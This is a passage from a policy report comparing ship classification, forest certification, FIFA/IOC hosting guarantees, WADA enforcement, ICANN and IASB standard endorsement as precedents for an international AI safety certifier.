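The Paris MoU will change how it grades classification societies in July 2027. Under its *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a society will need a detention rate below the overall average to get a high grade, and will get a low one if its rate is at least twice the average. Inspectors will also count a serious defect against whichever society issued or endorsed the related certificate, without judging whether that society was responsible. This leaves less room for argument, but a society will sometimes be marked down for damage that an owner neglected after the survey.

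A classification society's poor grade counts towards the risk profile that determines which ships inspectors target. This gives owners a reason to avoid badly rated societies, though it may not be strong enough. The Tokyo MOU rated Cosmos Marine Bureau and Union Bureau of Shipping low for both 2022 to 2024 and 2023 to 2025. From the first period to the second, inspections involving Cosmos fell only from 452 to 431, and those involving Union rose from 612 to 651. The periods overlap by two years, so a loss of clients would take time to appear, but neither society had been driven out of the market.

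Port inspectors also find abuses that the societies and flag states should have prevented. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* describes further cases of certificates extended beyond treaty limits. The previous year's report had raised serious concerns about improper conduct by certain flag states and societies, according to IIMS's *Tokyo MOU Annual Report 2024 published*. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships can avoid inspection by passing through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Other ships carry forged certificates, and Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the members are preparing guidance on handling such documents.

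### The Forest Stewardship Council

Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, without backing from insurers or a treaty. Governments at the Rio Earth Summit had failed to agree on a binding forest treaty the year before. The FSC writes standards for responsible forestry, and independent certifiers inspect forests against them. A second type of certificate tracks the wood through sawmills and factories, so that a buyer can trace a labelled product to certified sources.

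FSC members vote in three chambers, for economic, social and environmental interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, divided equally between members from richer and poorer countries. Timber companies therefore cannot outvote the other two chambers, however many of them join. This addresses a problem Büthe and Mattli found in standards committees, where industry can afford to send the most people. Governments have no chamber, however, so the arrangement makes the FSC answerable to a wider range of private interests but not to states.

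The FSC also separated checking certifiers from writing standards. It set up Assurance Services International, which accredits certifiers, can suspend them, and observes their audits. The forest owner still chooses and pays the certifier, as a shipowner does, but under the FSC a body that the owner does not pay can examine the audit.

Governments have given FSC certificates different amounts of legal weight. Britain's central government accepts them, along with certificates from the rival scheme PEFC, as evidence that the timber it buys is legal and sustainable. Guatemala required holders of logging concessions in the Maya Biosphere Reserve to obtain FSC certification. The EU's more cautious 2023 deforestation regulation lets a company use certification as information when it assesses a product's risk, but the company remains legally responsible for its own checks. This approach allows a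 government to benefit from private inspections without having to accept their results.

The effect of certification on forests varies with the place and the outcome measured. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) compared Indonesian villages in certified logging concessions with similar villages in uncertified ones, and estimated that certification had reduced deforestation by about five percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) found no statistically detectable effect on deforestation in Mexico. Zwerts and colleagues (2024) used 1.3 million camera-trap photographs from 14 logging concessions in western equatorial Africa and recorded mammals more often in the certified concessions, with the greatest difference for larger species.

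These results are compatible, since certified companies could control hunting better without clearing less land. As with the studies of ISO 14001, any difference may partly reflect which owners choose to apply. An owner who plans to turn a forest into farmland has little reason to apply, and a voluntary scheme does nothing to stop him. An AI certificate would have the same weakness if the most careless developers could sell their systems without one.

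### Why a hull is easier to inspect than an AI model

The certification of ships and forests shows that private inspection can work alongside public supervision across borders. It provides much less evidence that anyone can inspect an AI model well enough to certify it as safe. A ship surveyor can measure the thickness of a corroded steel plate and compare it with a minimum that engineers derived from known loads and past failures. AI evaluators have no comparable basis for estimating how much a good test result reduces the chance of a dangerous failure later. A ship also has to enter a port to unload, where inspectors can board it, but a developer can offer a model abroad over the internet.

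The method of grading certifiers would also be hard to apply to AI. The Paris MoU grades a classification society only if it has at least 60 inspections in three years, because a smaller sample is a poor measure of its performance. Few companies develop frontier models, so a certifier might assess only a handful of clients in that time. If the worst failures were also rare, a careless certifier could go for years without a visible mistake. States could not wait for enough failures to compare certifiers, so they would have to judge each one by examining its methods and repeating some of its tests.

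## Case histories of hosting: FIFA, the Olympic movement and anti-doping

FIFA and the International Olympic Committee (IOC), both private associations under Swiss law, can make legal changes a condition of hosting their events. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports organisations run jointly, relies on the same events to enforce its rules. *The dynamics of de-delegation* (Geeraert and Drieskens, 2020) cites research showing that sports bodies have sometimes changed domestic policy against a government's will.

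### What a host government promises

A national football association submits the bid for a World Cup, but FIFA also asks the government for signed guarantees. These cover what only a state can provide, such as visas and work permits for staff, exemptions from tax and customs duties, security, and legal protection for sponsors' rights. Some need new legislation, so ministers are promising laws that their legislature has yet to pass. They sign while other countries are still bidding, when refusing a guarantee could lose them the tournament.

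The IOC asks for similar commitments. After London won the bid to host the 2012 Olympics, Parliament passed an act in 2006 that restricted advertising and street trading near the venues and barred businesses from implying a connection with the Games.

Brazil won the right to host the 2014 World Cup in 2007, after its government had given FIFA such guarantees. A federal statute on the rights of sports fans kept alcohol out of stadiums to curb violence, but the brewer of Budweiser was one of FIFA's main sponsors. Some members of Brazil's Congress wanted to keep the restriction. In January 2012 FIFA's secretary general, Jérôme Valcke, said publicly that the sale of beer was not negotiable.

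President Dilma Rousseff signed the General World Cup Law, Law 12.663, in June 2012. It suspended the relevant article of the fans' statute for the World Cup and the previous year's Confederations Cup but did not expressly authorise beer, which left FIFA to deal with some Brazilian states' own bans. The law also let FIFA control trade in zones of up to two kilometres around the venues, created temporary criminal offences for misusing FIFA's symbols, and made the federal government liable to FIFA for damage from security incidents.

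By then FIFA would have found it hard to move the tournament, so its leverage probably came less from threatening to do so than from the promise made in 2007, which ministers could cite when they asked Congress to pass the law. The change was also temporary, and a government may accept a rule for a month of football that it would never accept permanently. Brazil's case is therefore only limited evidence that an AI certifier could use an award to obtain lasting regulation.

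Qatar, which restricts alcohol mostly to licensed hotels and similar venues, had agreed to beer sales within the stadium grounds at the 2022 World Cup. On 18 November, two days before the opening match, FIFA announced after talks with the Qatari authorities that only alcohol-free beer would be sold there. Fans could still buy ordinary beer at an official fan festival. The beer sponsor complained, but FIFA had no other host available. FIFA might have been able to insist on the sales if Qatar had still wanted something else from it.

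### Why governments took authority back from sport

Until 1999 the IOC and the sports federations also made the international rules on doping. Geeraert and Drieskens treat this as authority that governments had granted, often tacitly, and could in principle revoke. Governments rarely revoke such authority because they usually lack the private body's expertise and would have to agree among themselves on a replacement. Closer oversight is easier.

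Geeraert and Drieskens argue that five things must happen for a reversal. The private body's conduct must seriously harm governments' interests, and governments must blame its institutions, because otherwise they would only demand better policies. The body must then fail to reform in time, someone must propose a workable alternative, and every government able to block the proposal must accept it.

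In July 1998 French police uncovered systematic doping in the Tour de France. In November it emerged that several IOC members had taken bribes from Salt Lake City's bid committee for the 2002 Winter Olympics. At a conference in Lausanne in February 1999, the IOC proposed an anti-doping agency under its own leadership. American, British and German representatives attacked the IOC's honesty and competence, and governments rejected the plan. The IOC set up a reform commission in March, but the commission proposed nothing until October.

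Governments had more trouble agreeing on an alternative. Britain's sports minister suggested giving the agency to the United Nations, and France suggested an agency of government representatives and independent experts. But even committed governments did not want to pay the full cost, and some doubted that they had jurisdiction over sports federations. France then revised the IOC's plan to give governments half the seats on the board. The IOC accepted in June on condition that governments also paid half the costs, and WADA came into existence on 10 November 1999.

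Geeraert and Drieskens compare this with match-fixing, where governments left the rules to sport. The IOC and some federations had acted early and visibly, although there was little evidence that their measures worked, and officials saw no need for a new agency. The study draws on documents and 19 interviews, and its account of 1999 is persuasive. The comparison is less informative about the model as a whole, because the match-fixing case failed at the first step and so cannot show whether the later steps are necessary.

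Governments that wanted to take authority back from an AI certifier would probably also have few alternatives. If the certifier employed most of the people who could test frontier models, governments might end up adapting its organisation, as France did with the IOC's plan.

### How WADA is built

Governments and the Olympic movement are equally represented in WADA's decision-making bodies, and each provides half of its core funding. Geeraert and Drieskens nevertheless conclude that the Olympic movement controls WADA in practice, because governments know less about the subject and disagree with one another.

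WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code, which sets out the prohibited conduct, procedures and penalties. Sports federations and national anti-doping organisations sign the Code, while governments back it through a 2005 UNESCO convention. Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth (2026) report that 191 states have ratified the convention, and read it as requiring states to follow and enforce the Code. However, Article 4 of the convention commits states only to the Code's principles. The Code itself is attached for information and does not bind them under international law.

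WADA varies the severity of those penalties. In September 2021 its executive committee found eight organisations non-compliant, and LawInSport's *WADA confirms non-compliance of five Anti-Doping Organizations* (2021) reprints its statement on the outcomes. Three of them, from Romania, Montenegro and Belgium's German-speaking community, had drafted acceptable rules and given dates for adopting them, so WADA's compliance committee asked to put them on a watchlist, which would give them four more months without penalty. Penalties for the other five differed: a small federation for a sport outside the Olympic movement lost its status as a signatory, the international federation for deaf basketball faced exclusion from major events, and the national organisations of Thailand, Indonesia and North Korea lost hosting rights, among other things.

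WADA also monitors whether other signatories apply these penalties, and it can take action against those that do not. It needs no customs officers or police, because each federation enforces the penalties to protect its own standing. Trager and colleagues proposed the same approach for AI, with enforcement as a condition of certification.

### Thailand, 2021 to 2022

Thailand had implemented the World Anti-Doping Code through a statute, the Anti-Doping in Sport Act of 2012, so it had to change national law when a new edition of the Code took effect on 1 January 2021. The Nation's *Anti-doping law adjusted, awaiting Cabinet green flag* (2021) reports that WADA wrote on 22 July asking for the amendment by 14 September. Thailand missed the deadline, and WADA's executive committee declared the country's anti-doping organisation non-compliant the same day. The committee sent a formal notice on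 15 September, which gave the organisation 21 days to dispute the finding or the proposed penalties.

On 21 September the Thai Cabinet instructed the sports ministry, the government's legal advisers and others to prepare an amendment. According to the Sports Authority of Thailand's *SAT Governor to accelerate the amendment of the Anti-Doping Act* (2021), one purpose was to let the anti-doping agency operate fully independently. The agency did not dispute the notice, and the penalties took effect on 7 October. The table summarizes their terms from WADA's statement.

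| Consequence for Thailand | Duration |
|---|---|
| The anti-doping organisation loses WADA posts, programmes and funding, and cannot host WADA events | Until reinstatement |
| Its representatives cannot sit on the boards or committees of any signatory | Until reinstatement or one year, whichever is longer |
| The country "may not be awarded the right to host" regional, continental or world championships, or events run by major event organisers | The entire period of non-compliance |
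| The national flag does not fly at such events, except the Olympics and Paralympics | The next edition of the event or until reinstatement, whichever is longer |

These penalties were milder than some Thai officials implied. The Sports Authority warned that delay would leave the country unable to send teams abroad. But the International Weightlifting Federation (IWF) told its members in a letter, *Impact of the Non-Compliance of Thailand, Indonesia and DPRK*, that Thai athletes could still compete for Thailand and wear the flag on their uniforms, and that events already awarded could go ahead.

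The flag ban became embarrassing on 19 December, when two Thai players won the mixed doubles at the badminton world championships in Spain and the organisers raised the flag of the Thai badminton association. Thai PBS World's *Why Thailand is facing embarrassment on the sporting world stage* reports that fans and opposition politicians blamed the government. Nine days later the Cabinet approved an emergency decree, because an ordinary bill could have taken months. Deputy prime minister Wissanu Krea-ngam said further delay might cost 50 billion baht a year in lost business, according to Bangkok Post's *Anti-doping law 'fix' sped up for Wada*. He was defending a decision to legislate before Parliament had voted, which is a reason to treat his figure with some caution.

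The decree amended 24 sections of the 2012 act. RYT9's *The cabinet met on December 28, 2021* (2021), a copy of the official summary, lists changes to definitions and penalties, and to the structure of committees to secure their independence. The Royal Gazette published the amended law on 31 December, as The Nation's *Changes to Thailand's anti-doping law go through* (2021) reported. WADA's executive committee voted unanimously on 2 February 2022 to lift the penalties, according to The Nation's *WADA lifts global sports ban on Thailand* (2022). The vote came just over six months after WADA's letter and less than four months after the penalties began.

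In the terms of the inequality used earlier, Thailand gave way because it had little to lose by changing the law. The amendment threatened no large industry, while every voter who watched sport could see that the flag was missing. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a private body demanded, say, that a country restrict its most valuable AI company.

It also raises a question about democratic control. The Sports Authority's governor said on 22 December that WADA was satisfied with the draft. WADA, a foreign foundation, had therefore approved the text before the Cabinet did, and Parliament was due to consider it only after it took effect. Although Thailand had agreed to follow the Code, and governments hold half the seats on the body that adopts it, Thai legislators had little room to change anything.

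WADA can also act on poor enforcement. It penalised Indonesia and North Korea for weak testing programmes and required both to accept supervision by an approved third party, at their own expense, with up to six site visits a year. Indonesia regained compliance at the same time as Thailand, but North Korea did not, according to the notice in SILA International Lawyers' *WADA removes National Anti-Doping Organizations of Indonesia and Thailand*. A country that seldom hosts international events presumably has less to lose, and one that admits few foreigners is difficult to supervise.

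### Russia and the limits of inspection

The Russian doping scandal tested whether WADA could detect cheating organised by a state. Vitaly Stepanov, an employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, began sending WADA information in 2010. WADA set up a full investigation only after German television broadcast his account in December 2014. It defended itself by saying that it had no power to investigate on its own until the 2015 edition of the Code.

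After its investigators reported in November 2015, WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant. A further inquiry in 2016 found that Russian officials had swapped athletes' urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA recommended excluding Russia from the 2016 Summer Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, but the IOC left the decision to each sport's federation. This supports Geeraert and Drieskens's view that sports bodies kept control of the most important decisions. In 2019, after finding that the Russians had altered laboratory data, WADA imposed four years of penalties, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport later reduced to two.

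Russia has still not regained compliance. After an audit in September 2022, one critical demand remained, a change to the federal law on sport, according to Sport-Express's *У ВАДА больше нет претензий к законам России* (2026). The Russian president signed that change on 24 June 2026. WADA accepted the text but insists on auditing RUSADA before reinstating it, and considers sending auditors unsafe during the war with Ukraine. The newspaper suspects political bias and points out that anti-doping work continues in other conflict zones. But given RUSADA's history, WADA could hardly accept the law alone as proof of how the agency behaves.

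Thailand amended its law within three months of losing the right to fly its flag, whereas Russia took nearly four years after the audit. Many federations had excluded Russian teams because of the invasion of Ukraine, so satisfying WADA would not have let those teams return to international competition. A threat to exclude a country has less effect when other bodies have already excluded it for different reasons.

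The scandal also showed the danger of letting a host supervise its own event. In November 2026, more than twelve years after Sochi, WADA's board approved measures that restrict a host country's anti-doping organisation from planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at its own Games, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The equivalent for an AI certifier would be to stop a developer or its home government from choosing which models inspectors examine.

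### The United States withholds its dues

The United States has used its funding of WADA to demand an explanation of how the agency handled a group of doping cases. In 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned substance before the Tokyo Olympics. The Chinese authorities said that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food, and WADA did not appeal. The cases became public in 2024. An investigation commissioned by WADA cleared the agency, but members of both American parties were not satisfied, and the government began withholding its annual contribution.

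| Year | Amount withheld |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $3,624,983 |
| 2025 | $3,842,482 |
| 2026 | $3,957,756 |
| Total | $11,425,221 |

A spending law of February 2026 made payment to WADA conditional on an audit by outside anti-doping experts and independent auditors, to show that its governing bodies "are operating consistent with their duties". WADA refused the audit. Associated Press' *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026) quotes its president, Witold Bańka, listing the audits WADA already undergoes and insisting that contributions are not conditional.

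WADA's objection has some force. Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues* reports that WADA told Agence France-Presse there would be chaos if every government attached conditions to its dues. If conditions were allowed, a large contributor could use a demand for an audit to seek favourable treatment for its own athletes. But the audits WADA cited mostly concern its accounts and management, and would not necessarily examine whether it was right to accept the Chinese explanation, which is what the Americans wanted to know.

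The United States also lost influence by withholding the money. Under WADA's statutes, representatives of countries that have not paid cannot sit on its top decision-making bodies, so the American member lost his seat on the executive committee. In March 2026 the Associated Press reported that WADA was considering also banning officials of non-paying governments from sporting events. WADA replied that such a rule would not apply retroactively, and so would not cover the 2026 World Cup or the Olympics already awarded to Los Angeles and Salt Lake City, according to Reuters' *WADA refutes report it is mulling rule that could bar US officials* (2026).

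By late November 2026 neither side had given way. WADA approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, up 8.5 per cent. By September it had received 88 per cent of the government dues it had invoiced for 2026. Bańka had called WADA "financially very stable" in February, but in November its chief operating officer warned that further shortfalls could have severe consequences. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that WADA's risk committee ranks finances as the agency's biggest risk. WADA has already cut research funding, limited travel and left posts vacant.

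The Olympic movement matches what governments contribute to WADA, so WADA can lose a second dollar for each one that a government withholds. Russia has not paid either, though it blames sanctions and says that a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen its 2023 contribution.

The dispute shows how uneven financial accountability is. The American contribution for 2026 is equal to about 7 per cent of next year's budget, yet WADA has gone three years without American money and the audit has still not happened. A Mile A Minute puts the assessments for Botswana and Benin at $1,365 each. If either country withheld its dues over a bad decision, the loss would barely affect WADA's finances, and the country could lose its eligibility for a seat. An AI certifier that depended on state contributions would need another procedure for small countries to demand an explanation, and a reserve large enough to withstand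 pressure from a big one.

### A duty to consider the public interest

Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth argue in *Public enough* that WADA should have to consider the public interest when it uses its discretion. They point out that WADA does much of what a state does. It writes rules, advises on them, checks compliance, appeals against decisions much as a prosecutor would, and decides some disputes itself. Athletes have little choice but to accept this, because WADA's system controls access to nearly all major competition.

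Under the Code, a prohibited substance in an athlete's body is enough to presume guilt, and the athlete's intent affects only the penalty. Walsh and colleagues argue that such a strict rule needs a strong public justification. The Code mentions fair competition, athletes' health and the "spirit of sport", but it never defines whose interests count. WADA can also negotiate the outcome of cases and seize samples at its discretion, with no stated requirements for how it should decide.

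Walsh and colleagues propose a test modelled on those that public prosecutors in many countries use to decide whether a case is worth pursuing, given factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the age of the accused and the likely punishment. They argue that WADA would decide more consistently if it had to explain its decisions against a common standard.

The Chinese swimmers' case suggests why a public interest test could help. If WADA had published its reasons in 2021 for not appealing, critics could have examined them three years earlier. But the test is vague enough to justify many different decisions, and WADA would apply it to itself. The test would improve accountability mainly by forcing WADA to explain its decisions. Someone else, perhaps a court or an independent reviewer, would still need the power to reject a bad explanation.

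The argument would also apply to an AI certifier if governments or major buyers required its certificates. Certifying a model affects people who never agreed to the certifier's rules, so the certifier could reasonably be made to explain how it weighed their safety against the developer's interests.

### What an AI body could award

The analogy between sport and AI is limited because no private AI certifier awards anything that governments want as much as the World Cup. The closest equivalent in form is an international summit. But governments have run the main AI summits since the first one in Britain in 2023, and any government that lost the chance to host one could organise another. FIFA has more leverage because nobody else can offer a World Cup.

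The leverage that comes from offering a headquarters is harder to copy. Canada helped broker the agreements that set up WADA partly because it wanted the headquarters, which went to Montreal. WADA will hold an open contest in 2027 to choose its host city after 2031, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Ключевые решения WADA*. An AI body could hold a similar contest and require bidders to adopt certain laws. But it would have only one headquarters to offer, and moving it whenever the host broke a promise would be impractical, so it could run into the same problem FIFA had in Qatar.

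A certifier would do better in this respect to offer access to advanced models or computing power, similar to the incentive Trager and colleagues suggested. It could grant access in small amounts, suspend it when a country stopped complying and restore it later, much as WADA did with Thailand's hosting rights. Poorer countries might value such access highly, but countries with leading developers would value it less because they already have models and chips. Cutting off access could also do harm if a country then turned to a less safe system or lost tools it used for defence.

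An AI safety certifier would not own the models or the chips, so it would need developers and cloud companies to agree in advance to act on its decisions, as sports federations do for WADA. They would also have to accept penalties if they kept supplying a country it had suspended. Some companies would be reluctant to give up a large customer, and their home governments might forbid it.

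## Case histories of legitimacy: internet names and accounting standards

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's domain names, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes rules for company accounts. Their decisions take effect because network operators, companies and governments accept them. States and other outsiders influence ICANN mainly through powers they hold within it, whereas many states decide whether to make each IASB standard law.

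### ICANN and its American contract

Every web address ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .br, and computers find these through a central list called the root zone. ICANN, a nonprofit corporation founded in California in 1998, decides which top-level domains to add and signs contracts with the companies that run them. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2016), ICANN has no regulatory authority from any government and may not regulate what people put online.

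Until 2016 the US government had a power over ICANN that no other state had. ICANN kept the central records of internet names and numbers under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Verisign, the American company that edits the root zone, needed NTIA's approval for every change. Other governments had long objected to this arrangement, and in March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role, provided no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place.

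ICANN's board submitted a transition plan on 10 March 2016 and NTIA approved it on 9 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. Critics in Congress feared that the transition would give authoritarian governments more influence. Supporters expected the opposite, and the Service's *Should the U.S. Relinquish Its Authority Over the Internet Domain Name System?* summarises their argument that the United States could oppose intergovernmental control more convincingly once it had given up its own control.

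A federal court in Texas refused to stop the transfer, and the contract expired on 1 October, according to Strickling's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016). NTIA released Verisign from the approval requirement on 20 October.

ICANN remains subject to California law. In April 2020 the state's attorney general, who supervises charities there, urged ICANN to block an investment firm's purchase of the organisation that runs .org. ICANN's board withheld its consent about two weeks later. The board had other reasons to be wary of the sale, but no foreign official had the same legal authority over ICANN.

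### Powers inside the organisation

The new bylaws replaced American oversight with the Empowered Community, an association of five groups. The groups represent the bodies that allocate internet addresses, the operators of country domains, the businesses and other organisations concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. The association has legal standing under California law, so it can sue ICANN.

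The community can reject ICANN's budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes, and changes to the most important bylaws need its approval. It can also remove individual directors or the whole board. Before taking office, each director apart from the president signs a resignation letter that takes effect if the community votes for removal. Domain Incite, a news site about the industry, explains that a decision needs at least three groups in favour and no more than one against, though the bylaws require four in favour for some decisions.

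In 2024 ICANN's board proposed a bylaw that would have let the organisation switch off its accountability procedures in certain circumstances. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN to kill auction fund bylaws change*, reported that the board was preparing to drop the proposal because the community was not going to approve it. The board was expected to replace it with a narrower exemption for a $220 million grant programme, so the community got a concession without holding a vote.

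These powers are most useful to people who follow ICANN closely. The Number Resource Organization's *ICANN Empowered Community* lists nine powers. In 2026 the organisation, which represents the regional address registries, told its members that they could now consider rejecting ICANN's plans for the coming financial year, and directed them to 215 pages of plans, with the budgets in separate documents. A domain company can pay someone to read these documents, but a small government's communications ministry may have nobody to spare.

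The bylaws also strengthened independent review. Anyone harmed by ICANN's breach of its own rules can take the case to a panel of three. The claimant and ICANN each choose one member, and those two choose the third. ICANN pays the panel's costs, though each side normally pays its own lawyers. The panel's decision is meant to be binding and enforceable in court, but the panel can only decide whether ICANN followed its rules. It cannot replace the board's reasonable business judgment with its own or hear disputes over who runs a country's domain.

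Governments have a mostly advisory role in ICANN. All of them can join its Governmental Advisory Committee, but no government official can be a director. The board needs 60 per cent of its votes, or ten of its sixteen directors, to reject committee advice to which no member formally objected. It must then look for a solution that both sides can accept, and give its reasons if it finds none. When the board has followed such advice, the committee loses its vote on whether the community should challenge the decision. This prevents governments from both shaping a decision and helping to protect it from challenge.

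### The dispute over .amazon

In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Brazil and Peru objected that a private company would control a name that people in the Amazon region might want to use in the public interest. They added that the name matched part of the name of the eight-country Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization (ACTO), and that the region's governments had not agreed to the application. ICANN's rules did not require their agreement, because "Amazon" was not on its list of protected geographic names.

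The advisory committee met in Durban in July 2013 and advised ICANN to reject the applications, without giving reasons. The United States had earlier resisted this advice but had announced that it would stay neutral, which removed the main obstacle to consensus. In May 2014 the board committee in charge of new domains followed the advice.

Amazon asked for an independent review. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017) records testimony from an ICANN executive that consensus among governments set a bar "too high for the Board to say no". The panel ruled for Amazon. It held that governments did not have to explain their advice, but that the board had to identify a good public policy reason for following it. The board had simply deferred to governments, giving them a veto that ICANN's rules did not provide. The case fell under the older bylaws, so the panel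 could only recommend that the board reconsider.

Two of the panel's members also criticised the advisory committee for refusing a written submission from Amazon. The third, Howard Matz, agreed with the result but thought the panel had no authority to judge the committee's conduct. He doubted the refusal had made any difference. Amazon had already lobbied several governments, and he thought it was probably better equipped than any other applicant to make its case.

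The board then asked governments for their reasons, and they advised it to keep facilitating negotiations. ICANN's *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019) describes how those negotiations failed. The Amazon countries wanted a share in governing the domain. Amazon offered them nine domain names for non-commercial use under each ending, a block on up to 1,500 culturally important terms, and a joint steering committee. ACTO complained that the committee could only make suggestions. On 15 May 2019 the board accepted Amazon's proposal, and BTW Media's *Who could authorise .amazon* dates the contract to 19 December.

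The governments had essentially lost, although they got some concessions. Their case was not strong under ICANN's rules. One independent expert had found that the application would not cause the region material harm, and another had found that Brazil and Peru had no legal right to the name. The governments also passed up a chance to explain themselves. But they saw the name as part of their heritage, and did not accept that a private board in California should decide whether that was a good enough reason to refuse the application.

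An AI certifier could adopt the panel's principle that a government must state a reason if its objection is to defeat an application. That would make it harder for a state to block a foreign developer on a pretext. But some governments might find it difficult to explain a security concern in public, so the certifier would need a confidential procedure for those cases.

### How an accounting standard becomes law

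The IASB is an expert board in London. Its parent, the IFRS Foundation, is a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. The IASB publishes drafts for comment and then issues standards on matters such as when a company must record a loss. A standard has no legal force until a country or stock exchange requires companies to use it. South Africa requires companies to apply the standards as the IASB issues them. The EU decides whether to adopt each standard separately, through a process called endorsement.

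Under a 2002 regulation, companies whose shares or bonds trade on EU markets must prepare their group accounts using standards that the EU has endorsed. A private advisory group, EFRAG, studies each new standard and advises the European Commission. The Commission then drafts a regulation, and a committee of member states votes on it. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object. If neither does, the Commission adopts the regulation and the standard becomes law.

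To qualify for use in the EU, an accounting standard must be consistent with a true and fair view of a company's finances and produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable. It must also be "conducive to the European public good". This last criterion is political, so the EU can reject a standard that accountants consider technically sound.

The EU used endorsement to omit parts of IAS 39, the standard on how companies should value loans, deposits, derivatives and other financial instruments. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors disliked an option that let companies value almost any of these at current market prices, because a bank in trouble could have reported a profit when its own debts fell in value. Some banks, especially in France, objected instead to the rules on hedging. They used derivatives to protect themselves against changes in interest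 rates, but IAS 39 restricted how they could match these in their accounts with the customer deposits they were hedging. Their reported profits could swing even when the underlying risks cancelled out.

In November 2004 the Commission adopted IAS 39 without the disputed provisions, an omission known as the carve-out. The IASB narrowed the valuation option in June 2005, and the Commission adopted the narrower version that November. The disputed hedging provisions stayed out, and banks could still use that exception after IFRS 9 replaced most of IAS 39 in 2018. The EU had therefore won a change to the valuation option for every country that used the standard, and kept an exception on hedging for its own banks.

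Endorsement usually takes well over a year, but it can be much quicker.

| Standard | IASB issued it | EU adopted it | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to IAS 39 | 13 October 2008 | 15 October 2008 | 1 July 2008, retrospectively |
| IFRS 9 (financial instruments) | July 2014 | November 2016 | January 2018 |
| IFRS 16 (leases) | January 2016 | October 2017 | January 2019 |
| IFRS 17 (insurance) | May 2017, amended June 2020 | November 2021 | January 2023 |

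During the financial crisis, European finance ministers wanted their banks to be able to stop valuing some assets at collapsing market prices, as American banks could. Facing the prospect of another carve-out, the IASB made the emergency change without its normal public consultation. The EU therefore had its greatest influence over the IASB when others had little time to comment.

### The Monitoring Board

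Endorsement gives a state control over its own law but no formal say in who runs the IASB. The IFRS Foundation's trustees appoint the IASB's members and oversee its procedures, and until 2009 the trustees answered to no public authority. *SEC, Others to Oversee Global Accounting* (2009) contrasted this with the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the national standard-setter. Regulators proposed a remedy in 2007, and in January 2009 the trustees agreed to create a Monitoring Board of public authorities.

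The Monitoring Board approves the appointment of trustees and checks that they carry out their duties, according to the IASC Foundation (now the IFRS Foundation). It also reviews how the trustees fund the IASB (IAS Plus, *Monitoring Board*). It can refer an accounting problem to the IASB, which must respond, but it cannot approve or reject a standard. The IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) affirms the independence of standard-setting and calls for stable funding that does not depend on voluntary contributions.

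The Monitoring Board's members include the European Commission, the SEC and the financial authorities of Japan, Brazil and South Korea, according to IOSCO's *Monitoring Board of the International Financial Reporting Standards Foundation*. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, also has seats, including one for its committee on emerging markets. Most countries that use the standards must rely on IOSCO to represent them. The SEC has its own seat even though American companies must follow American accounting standards.

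The overseers and the people they oversee also come from the same small group. IAS Plus' *Monitoring Board elects chair, approves charter and MoU* reports that the board's first chair was Hans Hoogervorst, a Dutch financial regulator. He became chair of the IASB in 2011. His experience was relevant to both jobs, but a regulator who might later work for the standard-setter has some reason not to antagonise it.

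### Which states gain, and how long they wait

Governments have more equal power inside ICANN than they do through endorsement. Any member of the advisory committee can block advice by preventing a consensus, whatever the size of its economy. But a state that wants to stop a decision has to persuade every other government not to object, and the board can still reject the committee's advice. ICANN's home state also keeps an advantage despite the committee's rules, because local officials and courts have authority over the corporation.

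Endorsement favours states with large markets. The EU could obtain changes to IAS 39 because losing European companies would have badly damaged the IASB's claim to write global standards. A small country has the same legal right to leave out a paragraph, but doing so would put little pressure on the IASB and might make foreign investors trust its companies' accounts less. Small countries still benefit from a ready-made standard they could not afford to write. They can also refuse to make a rule part of their law, a final protection that ICANN's structure lacks.

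The two methods also cause delay at different points. Most ICANN decisions can take effect unless someone challenges them, so routine work continues while a disputed case may take years. Endorsement delays every standard, even those nobody objects to. This has been tolerable in accounting because the IASB gives companies several years to prepare, and the EU adopted all three of the recent standards in the table before they took effect.

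A two-year wait could leave AI safety tests out of date before a government approved them. States could instead approve the limits on risk in advance and let the certifier update its tests immediately, with a fixed period for states to object. They would have to watch the updates closely, since an easier test can weaken a limit without changing its wording. A state without its own AI experts would probably need to share experts with other states.

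### Can procedure and expertise replace a vote?

Critics of such bodies argue that people bound by a rule should be able to vote out those who write it. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman distinguish a technical deficit, the government's lack of specialist knowledge, from a democratic deficit, which arises when private companies choose values on everyone's behalf. They argue that only governments can remedy the democratic deficit, by setting minimum requirements and licensing the private bodies that check compliance. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes one such licensing scheme.

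ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet domain names, worked under delegation from the US government until 2016. It has since continued that work without a licence from any state, which counts against the view that private governance of this kind always needs one. It still depends on public law in other ways, since courts enforce its contracts and can enforce decisions against it.

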